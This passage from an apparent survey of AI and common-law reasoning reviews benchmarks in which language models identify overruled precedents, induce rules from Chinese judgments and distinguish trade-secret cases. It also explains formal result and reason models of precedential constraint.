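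GPT-5 also did worse on older opinions. It found the overruled cases in 82 per cent of opinions from 1954 onwards, but in only 35 per cent of those from before 1882. The second figure is rough because the oldest group had just 17 opinions. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less, from 75 to 65 per cent. If the weakness is real, it matters for combining cases into a rule, since lines of cases like the New York one often start in the nineteenth century.

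Express overruling is also the easy version of the problem, though it is still harder than the task in *LegalBench* (2023), an earlier collection of legal tests, where models only had to say whether a short excerpt overruled an earlier decision. In *MacPherson*, the word "overruling" occurs only in the dissent, so a model that searched Cardozo's majority opinion for that word would wrongly conclude that the wagon example in *Thomas* was still sound.

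Later courts more often weaken a case than overrule it. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case and asked them to classify how the court had treated it. They used 239 real citations from an expert's check of commercial citators, the services lawyers use to see whether a case is still good law. With five broad categories, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79 per cent of the time. With narrower categories, such as "criticised" and "questioned", GPT-5-mini did best, at 68 per cent.

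These scores are less impressive than they look. "Limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 citations, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labelled only 70 per cent of the 30 citations where the earlier case had lost its force altogether, which are the ones a lawyer most needs to catch. However, some of the finer distinctions hardly matter in practice, and the citators themselves make mistakes. A commercial service had wrongly flagged all ten of the neutral citations as negative.

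A model given an incomplete citator record could be worse at spotting a precedent that is no longer good law than a model given no record at all. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models on a similar task, checking whether cited documents other than court decisions were still in force. With a correct record, the models did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the record omitted some replacements, they caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention a problem. Warning them that the record was incomplete mostly restored the performance of three of the four models, but it also brought back their false alarms.

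### Asking models for the rule

*Legal Rule Induction* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the middle of the process, in which a model is given the cases and has to say what they have in common. Each problem used five to ten Chinese judgments that had cited the same articles of a statute. Fan and colleagues removed the citations, so a model had to work from the facts, the procedural history, the court's reasoning and the result. It then had to state the rules that the judgments shared. Each rule needed a condition, a legal consequence, and something that a person may, must or must not do.

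An automated process, in which the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the rules, produced 5,121 sets of cases from more than nine million judgments on a public Chinese database. Of these sets, 4,552 were for training models and 569 for testing them. For the main test, three law graduate students wrote out the rules for 216 sets.

The answers include two kinds of rule. Written rules come from statutes and must apply to every case in the set. Unwritten rules reflect what judges do without a statute requiring it, and must apply to more than half of the cases. Fan and colleagues scored each kind by recall, the share of the annotators' rules that a model found. They also measured precision, the share of the model's rules that were correct. DeepSeek-V3 did the marking, and human reviewers agreed with about 97 per cent of a sample of its final marking decisions.

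| Model and method | Written rules found (%) | Unwritten rules found (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked directly | 75 | 43 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 56 | 28 | 72 |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 42 | 14 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked directly | 66 | 48 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with repeated checking | 85 | 65 | 57 |
| Ministral-8B, before extra training | 49 | 21 | 45 |
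| Ministral-8B, after extra training | 83 | 58 | 72 |

Every model found more of the written rules than the unwritten ones. Models have probably seen the Chinese codes in training, so they may recognise a written rule even without its citation, and the low scores on unwritten rules may be a better measure of their ability to generalise from cases. But in a trial on 20 sets, any two annotators agreed on 87 to 90 per cent of the written rules that either listed, and only 55 to 57 per cent of the unwritten ones. A model that finds 43 per cent of one agreed list may therefore have missed real rules, or may have listed others that a different annotator would have accepted.

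Many of the unwritten rules also wouldn't count as a ratio in a common-law court. Fan and colleagues give the example that male defendants in China often receive harsher sentences than female defendants for comparable offences. This describes how judges behave, but no lawyer could cite it as a reason to give a new defendant a longer sentence.

Telling models to think step by step generally made them more cautious. A larger share of the rules GPT-4o proposed were correct, but it found fewer correct rules overall, and most of the other models changed in the same direction. This could help a lawyer who wants one reliable rule, but it is harmful if the model misses the rule that decides the client's case.

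Fan and colleagues name two main failures, over-generalisation and hallucination. A rule over-generalises when it leaves out a condition that the cases require. In the New York line, "a manufacturer is liable to anyone its product injures" would over-generalise because it ignores the saw and boiler cases. Fan and colleagues suspect this failure because, when they put more cases into a set, models found more of the rules but a smaller share of what they proposed was correct. A hallucinated rule is about something that isn't in the judgments. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, produced rules about tax obligations and traffic negligence when none of the cases involved either. That is a very small model, so the example is poor evidence of how often a large one would do the same.

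### Checking and training

Fan and colleagues built a procedure called SILVER that resembles how lawyers test a proposed rule against the cases and restate it. A model proposes some rules and checks whether each applies to more than half of the cases. It keeps those that pass, then looks for new rules to cover whatever they leave out. The cycle repeats until no new rule passes or the procedure reaches a set limit.

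SILVER greatly improved recall. With it, DeepSeek-V3 found 85 per cent of the written rules, up from 66, and 65 per cent of the unwritten ones, up from 48. But SILVER didn't make the rules more accurate. Compared with asking the models directly, precision fell for two of the five models when every rule was counted equally, and for four when precision was averaged over sets of cases. Compared with telling the same models to think step by step, it fell for all five, by 8 to 13 points when every rule was counted equally. SILVER also used the most computation.

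The check on each rule is weak, which may explain why it didn't raise precision. A vague rule applies to more cases than an exact one, so it is more likely to pass. The model also checks its own rules, and nothing makes it look for a case that a rule gets wrong. Cardozo's condition about new tests came from a losing case, and SILVER has no step that would lead a model to it.

Extra training helped more. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, adjusting their weights with further examples of the task from automatically built training sets. Ministral-8B's recall, the share of the written rules it found, rose from about half to 83 per cent, and its precision rose from 45 to 72 per cent. On a measure that combines the two, it scored 73, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far larger model, scored 67.

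So small models can learn to do well on this benchmark, but it is less clear whether they learned to synthesise rules in general. The annotators' guidelines followed the same instructions that DeepSeek-R1 had used to write the training answers, so some of the gain probably comes from learning what kind of rule the markers wanted and how to lay it out. The training and test cases also fall under the same Chinese codes, and a model could have learned the contents of those codes during training. Separating these explanations would require testing the trained models on cases from an area of law, or a country, that was missing from their training.

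### Fitting most of the cases is not enough

The majority requirement is the biggest difference between this benchmark and common-law synthesis. The rule that manufacturers are liable to anyone their products injure would meet that requirement, because strangers won four of the six New York cases in the table above. But it would fail in a New York court, where the other side would cite *Loop* and *Losee*, binding decisions that went the other way. A lawyer has to explain those decisions, distinguish them or persuade the court to overrule them.

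Fan and colleagues chose a majority standard because they wanted general patterns rather than isolated exceptions, which is reasonable for finding out what Chinese judges usually do. They also left rules with exceptions for future work. But the law in the New York cases was a general rule with an exception for dangerous things, and the judges disagreed only about how far the exception went.

In other ways the benchmark is easier than a lawyer's task. Fan and colleagues had already grouped the cases by the statute they rested on, so the models never had to separate, say, warranty cases from negligence cases. The judgments averaged about 570 Chinese characters, far shorter than most appeal court opinions. The models also didn't have to consider which court had decided a case or whether it was still good law. High scores would therefore not show that a model could do a lawyer's task, but low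 scores suggest that the models tested would struggle with it. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores probably don't reflect what the best current systems can do.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the related skill of using past cases correctly when deciding a new one. The models had to approve or deny requests under written rules. Four tended to follow the recorded outcomes of closely similar past cases, and DeepSeek did so even when instructed not to rely on them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable tendency to follow past outcomes.

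In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, when past cases were shown without their outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. Perhaps an ordinary request looks weak beside a strong one. A court that follows precedent should do the opposite, if the past cases affect its decisions at all. But the models had a written rule to apply, so the result does not show what they would do if they had to work out the rule from the cases.

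### Learning rules without a language model

Some researchers prefer a program whose rules anyone can inspect. *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (Blass and Forbus, 2023) presents one that works with logical descriptions of who did what to whom. The program compares two cases by matching the people and actions that play the same part in each, then merges the cases into a general description that records how often each fact occurs. It adds further cases in the same way. It then drops the facts that occur in fewer than 60 per cent of the cases and turns the rest into an if-then rule.

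Blass and Forbus point out that comparing cases can reveal unnecessary conditions in a rule a judge has declared. If one judge announces that three facts together make someone liable, and a later judge finds someone liable with only two of them, the later case shows that the third fact was never necessary.

The program's learned rules gave the right answer in 47 of 100 Illinois cases of assault, battery and trespass. LegalBERT got 33 right and GPT-J got 12 on its first attempt, but both language models were already old at the time. The program was scored as correct on a losing claim whenever its rules failed to produce liability, so a program with no rules would have scored 29 by getting every losing claim right. The learned rules got 24 of those 29 claims right, but only 23 of the 71 successful ones.

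A person can see from the program's rules which condition caused a mistake, which is much harder with a language model's weights. But the program worked from simplified English descriptions of the facts, and it learned its rules only from cases in which somebody was liable. Blass and Forbus reasoned that losing claims have little in common except that they failed. The exploding boiler case is a reason to doubt that, because the claim failed and yet showed why the buyer's test mattered. The program also builds its rules from facts that the case descriptions share. A jar of belladonna, a scaffold and a coffee urn have almost nothing in common except that each is likely to hurt someone if its supplier is careless, and a plain description of the facts might leave that out.

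## How much the decided cases settle

The New York decisions before *MacPherson* did not force the court to decide either way. Simple arithmetic suggests that most possible disputes also have no precedent that dictates the outcome, although it exaggerates the problem for the disputes that people actually have.

### When a precedent compels a result

The most cautious way to use a precedent is to treat it as binding only when the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning. The philosopher John Horty made it precise in the result model, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) states in terms of factors, the recurring facts that each favour one side. A precedent that the plaintiff won compels a win for the plaintiff in a new case if:

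- the new case has every pro-plaintiff factor that the precedent had;
- the new case has no pro-defendant factor that the precedent lacked.

Let P and D be the sets of factors favoring the plaintiff and the defendant in the precedent, and P′ and D′ the corresponding sets in the new case. If the plaintiff won the precedent, the conditions are P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D, where ⊆ means "is contained in". If the defendant won, they are D ⊆ D′ and P′ ⊆ P.

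Judges often rest a decision on fewer facts than the winner had in its favour. In Horty's reason model, which develops Lamond's account of precedent, a decision constrains later courts through its stated reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines this reason as a subset of the winner's factors that the judge considers enough to outweigh everything on the other side. For the precedent to bind, a new case needs only the winner's factors that are in the reason, and the condition about the defendant's factors stays the same.

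Suppose a company with a unique product took security measures to protect its secret. But competitors could reverse-engineer the product, and the company had revealed the secret to the defendant in negotiations. The company wins, and the judge gives the security measures as the reason. Later disputes each differ from this one in a single way:

| What is different in the new case | Compelled under the result model? | Compelled under the reason model? |
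|---|---|---|
| The defendant also bribed an employee | yes | yes |
| Nobody could reverse-engineer the product | yes | yes |
| The product is not unique | no | yes |
| The security measures were too weak to count | no | no |
| The company also told outsiders the secret | no | no |

A "no" leaves the court free to decide either way.

A precedent settles more if the loser had a good case. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, imagines a buyer who pays $50 for fifty widgets under an oral agreement and sues when the seller doesn't deliver. If the seller has no defence, a win for the buyer settles almost nothing, because it binds later courts only when the seller again has no defence. But if the price of components had soared, so that the widgets would cost $10,000 to make, and the court still enforced the agreement, later courts could no longer accept that hardship alone as an excuse. If widgets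 then became illegal, a court could distinguish the precedent and find for the seller, and that decision would also bind later courts.

### Counting the possible disputes

CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁶, or 67,108,864, possible combinations. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) use this figure in *Precedential Constraint* to argue that the result model will rarely constrain a judge.

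The company's win in the example had two factors on each side. Under the result model, the precedent compels a result in a new case only if that case has both of the pro-plaintiff factors and no pro-defendant factors beyond the original two. The case may have any of the other 11 pro-plaintiff factors (2¹¹ sets) and any of the two pro-defendant factors (2² sets). That makes 2¹³ of the 2²⁶ possible combinations, or 1 in 8,192. The reason model requires only one specific pro-plaintiff factor, so the count doubles to 2¹⁴, or 1 in 4,096.

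More generally, if there are n possible factors on each side, a precedent with r factors in the court's reason and d factors for the loser covers 1 in 2ⁿ⁺ʳ⁻ᵈ combinations. Each extra factor in the reason halves the number of combinations covered, and each extra factor for the loser doubles it. A hundred precedents like the company's, even if no two covered the same combination, would settle about 1.2 per cent of the possibilities under the result model and 2.4 per cent under the reason model.

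### Why real disputes are easier than this

The count treats every combination of factors as equally likely, but many of them can't happen. CATO has one factor for taking security measures and another for taking none, and a quarter of the combinations include both. Other impossible combinations include the factor for information that somebody has reverse-engineered but not the one for information that can be reverse-engineered.

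A combination picked at random would also have 13 factors on average, far more than a typical dispute. Bench-Capon and Atkinson report that in HYPO, CATO's predecessor, usually only four or five dimensions applied to a case. Among combinations with four or five factors, the company's win compels a result in about 1 in 220 under the result model and 1 in 60 under the reason model. These figures are calculated as if every such combination were equally common, but real disputes cluster because the same situations recur, such as employees leaving for competitors and companies revealing secrets in negotiations that fail.

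Lawyers also don't compare cases whole. To win, the plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it, and both questions break down further. Bench-Capon and Atkinson sort CATO's factors under five issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the parties had a confidential relationship. Each issue has between five and seven factors. That leaves only 320 combinations to settle, counting each issue separately, instead of 67 million. (Their grouping omits three of the 26 factors.)

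They illustrate the difference with *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a dispute over a recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The distillery's two arguments were that the recipe was easy to copy and that Mason had disclosed it in negotiations. But the recipe was also unique, and the distillery knew it was confidential. In one precedent, a product's uniqueness had outweighed the ease of copying it. In another, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential had outweighed its disclosure in negotiations. If the cases are compared as wholes, neither precedent compels a win for Mason, because each lacks one of the distillery's arguments. If they are compared issue by issue, the first precedent settles in his favour that the recipe was valuable, and the second that there was a confidential relationship.

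One example applies the reason model to six cases, in an order chosen for the illustration. Comparing whole cases compelled the outcome in one of the six, and comparing issues compelled it in three. The plaintiff won all six, so the example cannot show whether comparing issues would sometimes compel the wrong result.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson also cite an experiment in which a program that compared issues could predict an outcome in 99.5 per cent of cases, against 73.1 per cent for one that compared whole cases. These figures do not measure how much the law settles, because a program can make a prediction even where no precedent binds. But they suggest that real disputes are not spread evenly over the 67 million combinations.

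Somebody still has to choose the issues and decide which factors belong under each. The trade-secrets researchers had help from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law that sets out the questions to ask. Even so, the *Mason* precedent can be read in two ways. The worked example relies on the recipe's uniqueness. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, points out that the court never mentioned uniqueness when it discussed how easy the recipe was to copy, and concludes that Mason's security measures were enough. A later plaintiff with good security and an ordinary product could use the case only on the second reading.

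### What stays open

Past cases leave some combinations of facts undecided, whichever way one compares the cases. In Rigoni's example, a person slips on ice outside a business. In one precedent the plaintiff won because the business had refused to clear the ice after a complaint. In another the business won because it had put out a traffic cone and tried salt, and the plaintiff fell after closing time. In the new case the business had not refused a request and had not used salt, so neither court's reason applies. The new case shares three factors with the first precedent and four with the second. But simply counting them would give ice covering the whole width of the pavement, a factor shared with the first precedent, the same weight as the neighbours' habit of clearing theirs, a factor shared with the second.

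In other disputes, the precedents conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* describes two trade-secret cases in which the first plaintiff won and the second lost, even though the second had more factors in its favour and fewer against it. Under the result model, a new case with the facts of either one would have to be decided for both sides. This can happen only when the precedents already include a losing plaintiff whose case was at least as strong as a winning plaintiff's.

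Precedents can conflict without anyone making an obvious mistake, since two courts of equal rank may distinguish the same higher decision in incompatible ways. Factors alone can't show which decision to follow. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) therefore adds the court that heard the case to each set of facts and puts the decisions in chronological order.

The third kind of gap comes from facts of degree, where the decided cases give only an upper and a lower bound. Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss whether someone who goes abroad has changed their fiscal domicile, roughly the place where they belong for tax purposes. Suppose one court treated an absence of 18 months as long enough to favour a change, and another treated six months as too short. Under the result model, 18 months or more is long and six months or less is short, but someone away for a year could argue either way. If the first court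 had said that anything over a year was long, the reason model would lower the upper bound to 12 months, leaving absences between six and 12 months unsettled.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) note in *Reasoning with Legal Cases* that a dispute becomes harder still when several of its facts fall into gaps like this. The facts may also interact. A shorter absence might be enough for someone who earned most of their income abroad. The court would then need to settle a trade-off between time and money, which takes more precedents than settling two separate thresholds. Changing a fact in the same direction also does not always help the same side. In a claim for careless driving, a lower speed usually helps the driver, but Rigoni points out that driving very slowly can be dangerous too.

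### Rules or comparisons

Legal theorists disagree about how judges should use a precedent, and how much precedents settle depends heavily on the answer. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin think that a judge should extract a strict rule from the earlier case and apply it whenever its conditions hold. A rule with one condition would then decide half of all 67 million combinations, instead of 1 in 4,096. But if another precedent produces a one-factor rule for the defendant, both rules apply to a quarter of all combinations and give opposite results.

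The main objection to strict rules is that courts distinguish precedents all the time. Stevens (2018) reports in *Reasoning by Precedent* that Alexander and Sherwin admit their account has no room for this, and would rather abolish distinguishing than accept an account under which precedents don't constrain anyone. Their position describes common-law courts poorly, though it may be a coherent proposal for reform. A less strict theory lets later courts amend the rule. Lamond objects that judges seem to distinguish a case as readily as they follow it, whereas changing an established rule ought to need special justification.

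This last disagreement affects outcomes less than it seems to. Horty proved that later courts that keep to the two formal limits on distinguishing (adding conditions and preserving earlier results) can reach exactly the decisions that the reason model allows. A theorist can therefore describe the same body of law as a set of amended rules or as a record of which reasons outweighed which.

Stevens also considers the reason model rule-based, because the judge first takes something from the precedent alone and then applies it to the new case. She prefers analogy, in which the judge considers both cases together and tries to match each fact the earlier court stressed with something in the new dispute. She argues that this draws the judge's attention to the strongest argument for following the precedent and to possible grounds for distinguishing it.

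Critics reply that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge can always find a similarity or a difference that suits them. Stevens herself gives the example of a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for the same thing, and claims to be consistent because one of them has a missing tooth. Alexander and Sherwin think only a rule can determine which similarities count. Stevens answers that the earlier court's opinion partly determines this, because a judge must find a match for everything in the ratio and may not treat as irrelevant what the earlier court treated as relevant.

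With those restrictions, the two approaches are much closer. Rigoni argues that the facts Stevens's judge has to match are factors under another name, since Stevens allows a judge to distinguish a precedent only by a difference that favours the other side. The approaches still disagree about whether a precedent has a fixed meaning. In the reason model it does, but somebody has to choose the factors and the court's reason before applying the model. In Stevens's account, the judge uses the new dispute to help choose among several acceptable readings of the old one. Rigoni objects that the law on road accidents could then change according to whether the vehicle in the new case was a car or a motorcycle. Stevens's account would also be hard to compute, since ten precedents with four readings each give 4¹⁰, or more than a million, versions of the case law.

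Rigoni finds neither account better overall, and suggests that some judges may reason in one way and some in the other. The reason model has one clear advantage in that it explains how decisions together build up a body of law, whereas Stevens's account compares one precedent at a time. Both accounts leave gaps, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that filling them takes knowledge of the world as well as of the cases.

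### Asking models to argue case against case

In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could follow a fixed procedure for deciding a new case from old ones. The cases were invented credit-card applications with ten factors, five favourable (such as a long employment history) and five unfavourable (such as a limited credit history).

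The procedure is a debate that starts from a default outcome, say rejection:

1. An opponent may challenge the default by citing an earlier approval, but only if the new application has all of its factors.
2. The default's defender may answer with an earlier rejection that has all the factors of that approval and at least one more. The new application must have all of these too.
3. The two sides continue until one has no answer. If the default survives, it is the outcome, and otherwise the opposite is.

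In one example, a bank had rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It had approved another applicant who had a limited credit history, an insufficient income and long-term employment. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval does not apply to her because she lacks two of its factors, the insufficient income and the long-term employment, so the procedure rejects her.

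Fungwacharakorn and colleagues made 50 sets of ten earlier cases, described in ordinary prose, and five new applications with between six and ten factors. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in three ways. In the first two, they gave the model all the cases at once, with or without the procedure. In the third, a hybrid system, the model read each earlier case separately and judged whether it applied and which factors it had, and an ordinary program then worked out who won the debate. The table averages their results over the two possible defaults.

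| Method | Correct with 6 factors (%) | With 8 factors (%) | With 10 factors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without the procedure | 57 | 54 | 49 |
| GPT-4o, with the procedure | 59 | 50 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, hybrid | 35 | 70 | 97 |
| Gemini, without the procedure | 59 | 50 | 45 |
| Gemini, with the procedure | 57 | 49 | 44 |
| Gemini, hybrid | 34 | 66 | 98 |

Explaining the procedure didn't help. Across all five sizes of application, GPT-4o averaged 47 per cent with the explanation and 55 per cent without it, and Gemini averaged 51 and 52. Both models sometimes just counted the favourable and unfavourable factors, even when the instructions told them to ignore which way each factor pointed.

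The hybrid's near-perfect scores with ten factors are less impressive than they look, because an application with all ten factors makes every earlier case relevant, so a model that tends to label cases relevant will be right. With six factors, only about one earlier case in 16 is relevant, and the models labelled many irrelevant cases as relevant. Even in relevant cases, they identified the factors correctly only about 80 per cent of the time.

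Simple guessing would have done well at both extremes. If the earlier approvals and rejections were about evenly split, guessing the default with six factors would be correct about seven times in ten, because usually no opposing case applies. With ten factors, guessing the opposite would almost always be correct. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite were well behind the best models by the end of 2025, so their failure to follow the procedure is weak evidence about current systems.

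The procedure can also give answers that a court bound by precedent could not. Suppose the new applicant in the example had a long employment history instead of a good relationship with the bank. The procedure would still reject her, because the earlier approval involved an insufficient income and hers is sufficient. Yet the bank approved someone with the same two factors and a worse income. Under the result model it would therefore have to approve her too, but a language model that gave this answer would have been marked wrong.

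## Telling whether a difference between two cases matters

A lawyer who wants to avoid following a precedent can always find some difference between the cases, but needs one that justifies a different result. Ashley (1987), in *Distinguishing*, illustrates this with a family argument. A boy who turns 13 next month asks why his 15-year-old sister can see *Little Shop of Horrors* at the cinema and he can't. His parents might answer that she is more mature, that the film ends after his bedtime, or that it has a PG-13 rating. She is also a girl, but that has no obvious bearing on the question, and she has more homework, but that is a reason for her to stay at home.

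The boy can dispute even the relevant differences. He can point out that Noah, who is also twelve, has seen the film, and argue that if it is for teenagers, someone a month short of 13 is close enough.

A distinction therefore needs a difference in the facts and a reason why that difference matters, and an opponent can attack either. A program can easily list differences, but explaining why one matters is harder because the explanation may depend on a long chain of inferences. Ashley's program HYPO simplified the problem by treating a difference as relevant if it concerned a kind of fact that had counted in earlier cases. In one of those cases, *Data General*, a company had disclosed its secret to 6,000 outsiders and still won. HYPO could distinguish that case from a dispute with 12,000 disclosures, because in trade-secret law more disclosure weakens the claim.

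### Factors, concerns and issues

HYPO's successor, CATO, was designed to teach law students which differences they could use to distinguish a precedent, which of those an opponent could play down, and how (Bench-Capon, *HYPO'S legacy*, 2017). Both companies in the *Data General* comparison told outsiders their secret, so CATO's factors, unlike HYPO's scales, would not capture the extra 6,000 disclosures.

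Many differences between two cases don't help the party trying to distinguish them, because they favour its opponent. *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) compares a dispute, *Motorola*, with *Aries*, an earlier case that the plaintiff won. In both, the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement and the plaintiff had taken security measures, so the plaintiff in *Motorola* would cite *Aries*. The defendant can reply with five differences. The two sides' products were identical in *Aries* but not in *Motorola*. The *Motorola* agreement also didn't specify what was secret, the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders, competitors already knew it, and the defendant had developed its own version independently. The defendant won't mention a sixth difference, that it had tried to bribe the plaintiff's employees, because this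 strengthens the plaintiff's case.

A list of five usable differences doesn't show which are serious. CATO uses a three-level hierarchy to show this. At the bottom are the 26 factors, each of which supports or undermines one or more broader concerns. Those concerns bear on the legal issues that decide the claim. For example, a defendant's knowledge that information was confidential supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality. That concern supports the plaintiff on whether there was a confidential relationship.

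The links in this hierarchy are reasons. A security measure is evidence that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, rather than a type of effort, and other evidence may point the other way. Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. In Bench-Capon's example, an agreement waiving confidentiality cancels an earlier promise not to disclose. But if the defendant both deceived the plaintiff and reverse-engineered the product, there may be no general answer to whether the defendant used questionable means, and a court would have to look at the facts of the case.

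### One distinction, worked through

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) turns CATO's hierarchy into a test for language models. In the paper's example, the precedent is a case in which a company sued a former employee over a trade secret and lost because it had taken no security measures. In the new case, another company has also taken no security measures and has signed an agreement waiving confidentiality, but its former employee knew that the information was confidential. The employee cites the precedent, and the company wants to distinguish it.

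1. Find the distinctions. A factor is a distinction if it helped the precedent's winner and is missing from the new case, or if it helps the other side in the new case and was missing from the precedent. The employee's knowledge qualifies, because it helps the company and the earlier company had nothing like it. The waiver is a difference but not a distinction, because it makes the new case even better for the employee.
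2. Try to emphasise the distinction. A lawyer can do this if the factor supports a concern or issue that has no support in the other case. The employee's knowledge supports notice of confidentiality, and nothing in the precedent did, so the company's lawyer can argue that this claim is stronger than the one that failed.
3. Try to downplay it. The opposing lawyer can do this by finding a different fact in the other case that supports the same concern or issue. The precedent contains no such fact.
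4. Decide whether it is significant. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other can't downplay it, so this one is.

The answer would be reversed if the employee in the precedent had signed a nondisclosure agreement. That agreement is also evidence of a confidential relationship, so the new employee's lawyer could reply that the earlier company had its own evidence on that issue and still lost.

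The full rules also give each link a strength. A factor with only a weak link to a concern does not support that concern if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong link to it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the significant distinction in their example suggests the precedent should not apply. A judge might well disagree, because the earlier company lost for doing nothing to protect its information, and the new company did nothing either. What the employee knew affects whether he misused a secret, but the company must first show that it had one. Someone who compared the cases issue by issue, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson propose, would find that the precedent still settles the secrecy issue and the company loses. A significant distinction in this sense is worth arguing about, but it may not change the result.

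### The test on 253 pairs of cases

Zhang and colleagues generated 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks. Every case had four factors, and an ordinary program computed the correct answers from the rules. The models received each case as a list of labels, such as "F6(p)" for security measures, which favour the plaintiff. Each set of instructions included definitions, steps to follow and a solved example. For the tasks that needed the hierarchy, the models received it as a text diagram.

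All six models listed the distinctions correctly in every pair of cases. The five reasoning models scored between 65 and 92 per cent at judging whether a given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, but between 11 and 34 per cent at finding all the significant distinctions in a pair.

Part of that second fall comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every significant distinction and nothing else, so one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The one pair from the final task that Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail has four distinctions, and pairs drawn at random would average between three and four. As a rough guide to how much the scoring could explain, the last column shows the score a model would get if every pair had four distinctions and it judged each one independently and as accurately as it did in the single-distinction task.

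| Model | Judging one distinction (%) | Finding all significant distinctions (%) | Expected if errors simply compound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 23 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 22 | 54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 79 | 34 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77 | 23 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65 | 11 | 18 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30 | 0 | 1 |

Compounding accounts for nearly all of the fall for Qwen3 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but less than a third of the fall for GPT-5. Even if every pair had eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can produce, GPT-5 should have scored about 52 per cent.

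So something else went wrong for GPT-5, and to a lesser extent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues tailored their pairs to each task, so the distinctions in the final task may have been harder to judge. GPT-5 may have lost track when it had several to work through. Or it may have read one of the rules differently from the program that produced the answers, and so repeated the same mistake. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, because the task gave no partial credit. A model that judged each of four distinctions correctly 70 per cent of the time would score 24 per cent, about what GPT-5 got. Zhang and colleagues write that performance "collapses" on this task, which suggests a worse failure than 70 per cent accuracy on each distinction.

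### A missed path

A distinction is significant only if the other case has no support of its own for any concern or issue that the distinction supports. If it has support for even one, the opponent can downplay the distinction. A model that misses a single path through the diagram can therefore get the answer wrong.

In a reasoning trace that Zhang and colleagues examined, gpt-oss-120b wrongly called a distinction between two cases significant. The defendant had won the precedent. In the new case the two sides' products were identical, a factor that favours the plaintiff and was absent from the precedent. Identical products suggest that the defendant used the plaintiff's information, which in the hierarchy supports the issue of whether the defendant used improper means. The model searched the precedent for anything that supported either issue and found nothing. But the defendant in the precedent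 had used invasive techniques to get the information, and this supports improper means through a different concern in the hierarchy. Under the rules of the test, the opponent could therefore downplay the distinction.

It is less clear whether a lawyer would accept that reply, which amounts to saying that identical products don't matter much because the earlier plaintiff had evidence of spying. As Bench-Capon describes CATO, one factor can stand in for another if they are siblings, that is, if both bear directly on the same concern. If they are only cousins, which connect higher in the hierarchy, the distinction stays significant. By that standard gpt-oss-120b gave the right answer, but only by luck, because it did so without identifying the path between the two factors or assessing whether it was too remote.

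Choosing how far up the hierarchy to look raises the same level-of-generality problem as *Donoghue v Stevenson*. Almost any two facts that help a plaintiff serve the same purpose if they are described abstractly enough. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) describes algorithms in CATO that set the level of abstraction for a difference according to the cases being compared. The test instead uses the same level for every pair.

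Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about where to look for the substitute fact. They instruct the models to look in the other case, but in their published worked example they look in the same case as the distinction. The example's answer happens to be the same either way. The discussion of the gpt-oss-120b trace follows the instructions, so the answer key probably does too.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

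Zhang and colleagues report that models consistently used more tokens, or short pieces of text, in their reasoning when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, a finding that gave the study its title. GPT-5 used 4,456 tokens on average when it misjudged a single distinction, against 3,081 when it was right. When it had to find all the significant distinctions, its wrong answers took 20 per cent more tokens than its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops when a problem is difficult.

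"Consistently" is too strong, because Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both tasks, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference in the final task was negligible. The other models' longer reasoning on wrong answers could be because some pairs are harder. A pair with many paths through the hierarchy takes longer to analyse and offers more chances for error, so it would tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers, even if the extra reasoning was helping. To find out whether long reasoning does harm, one would have to run the same pairs several times with different limits on its length.

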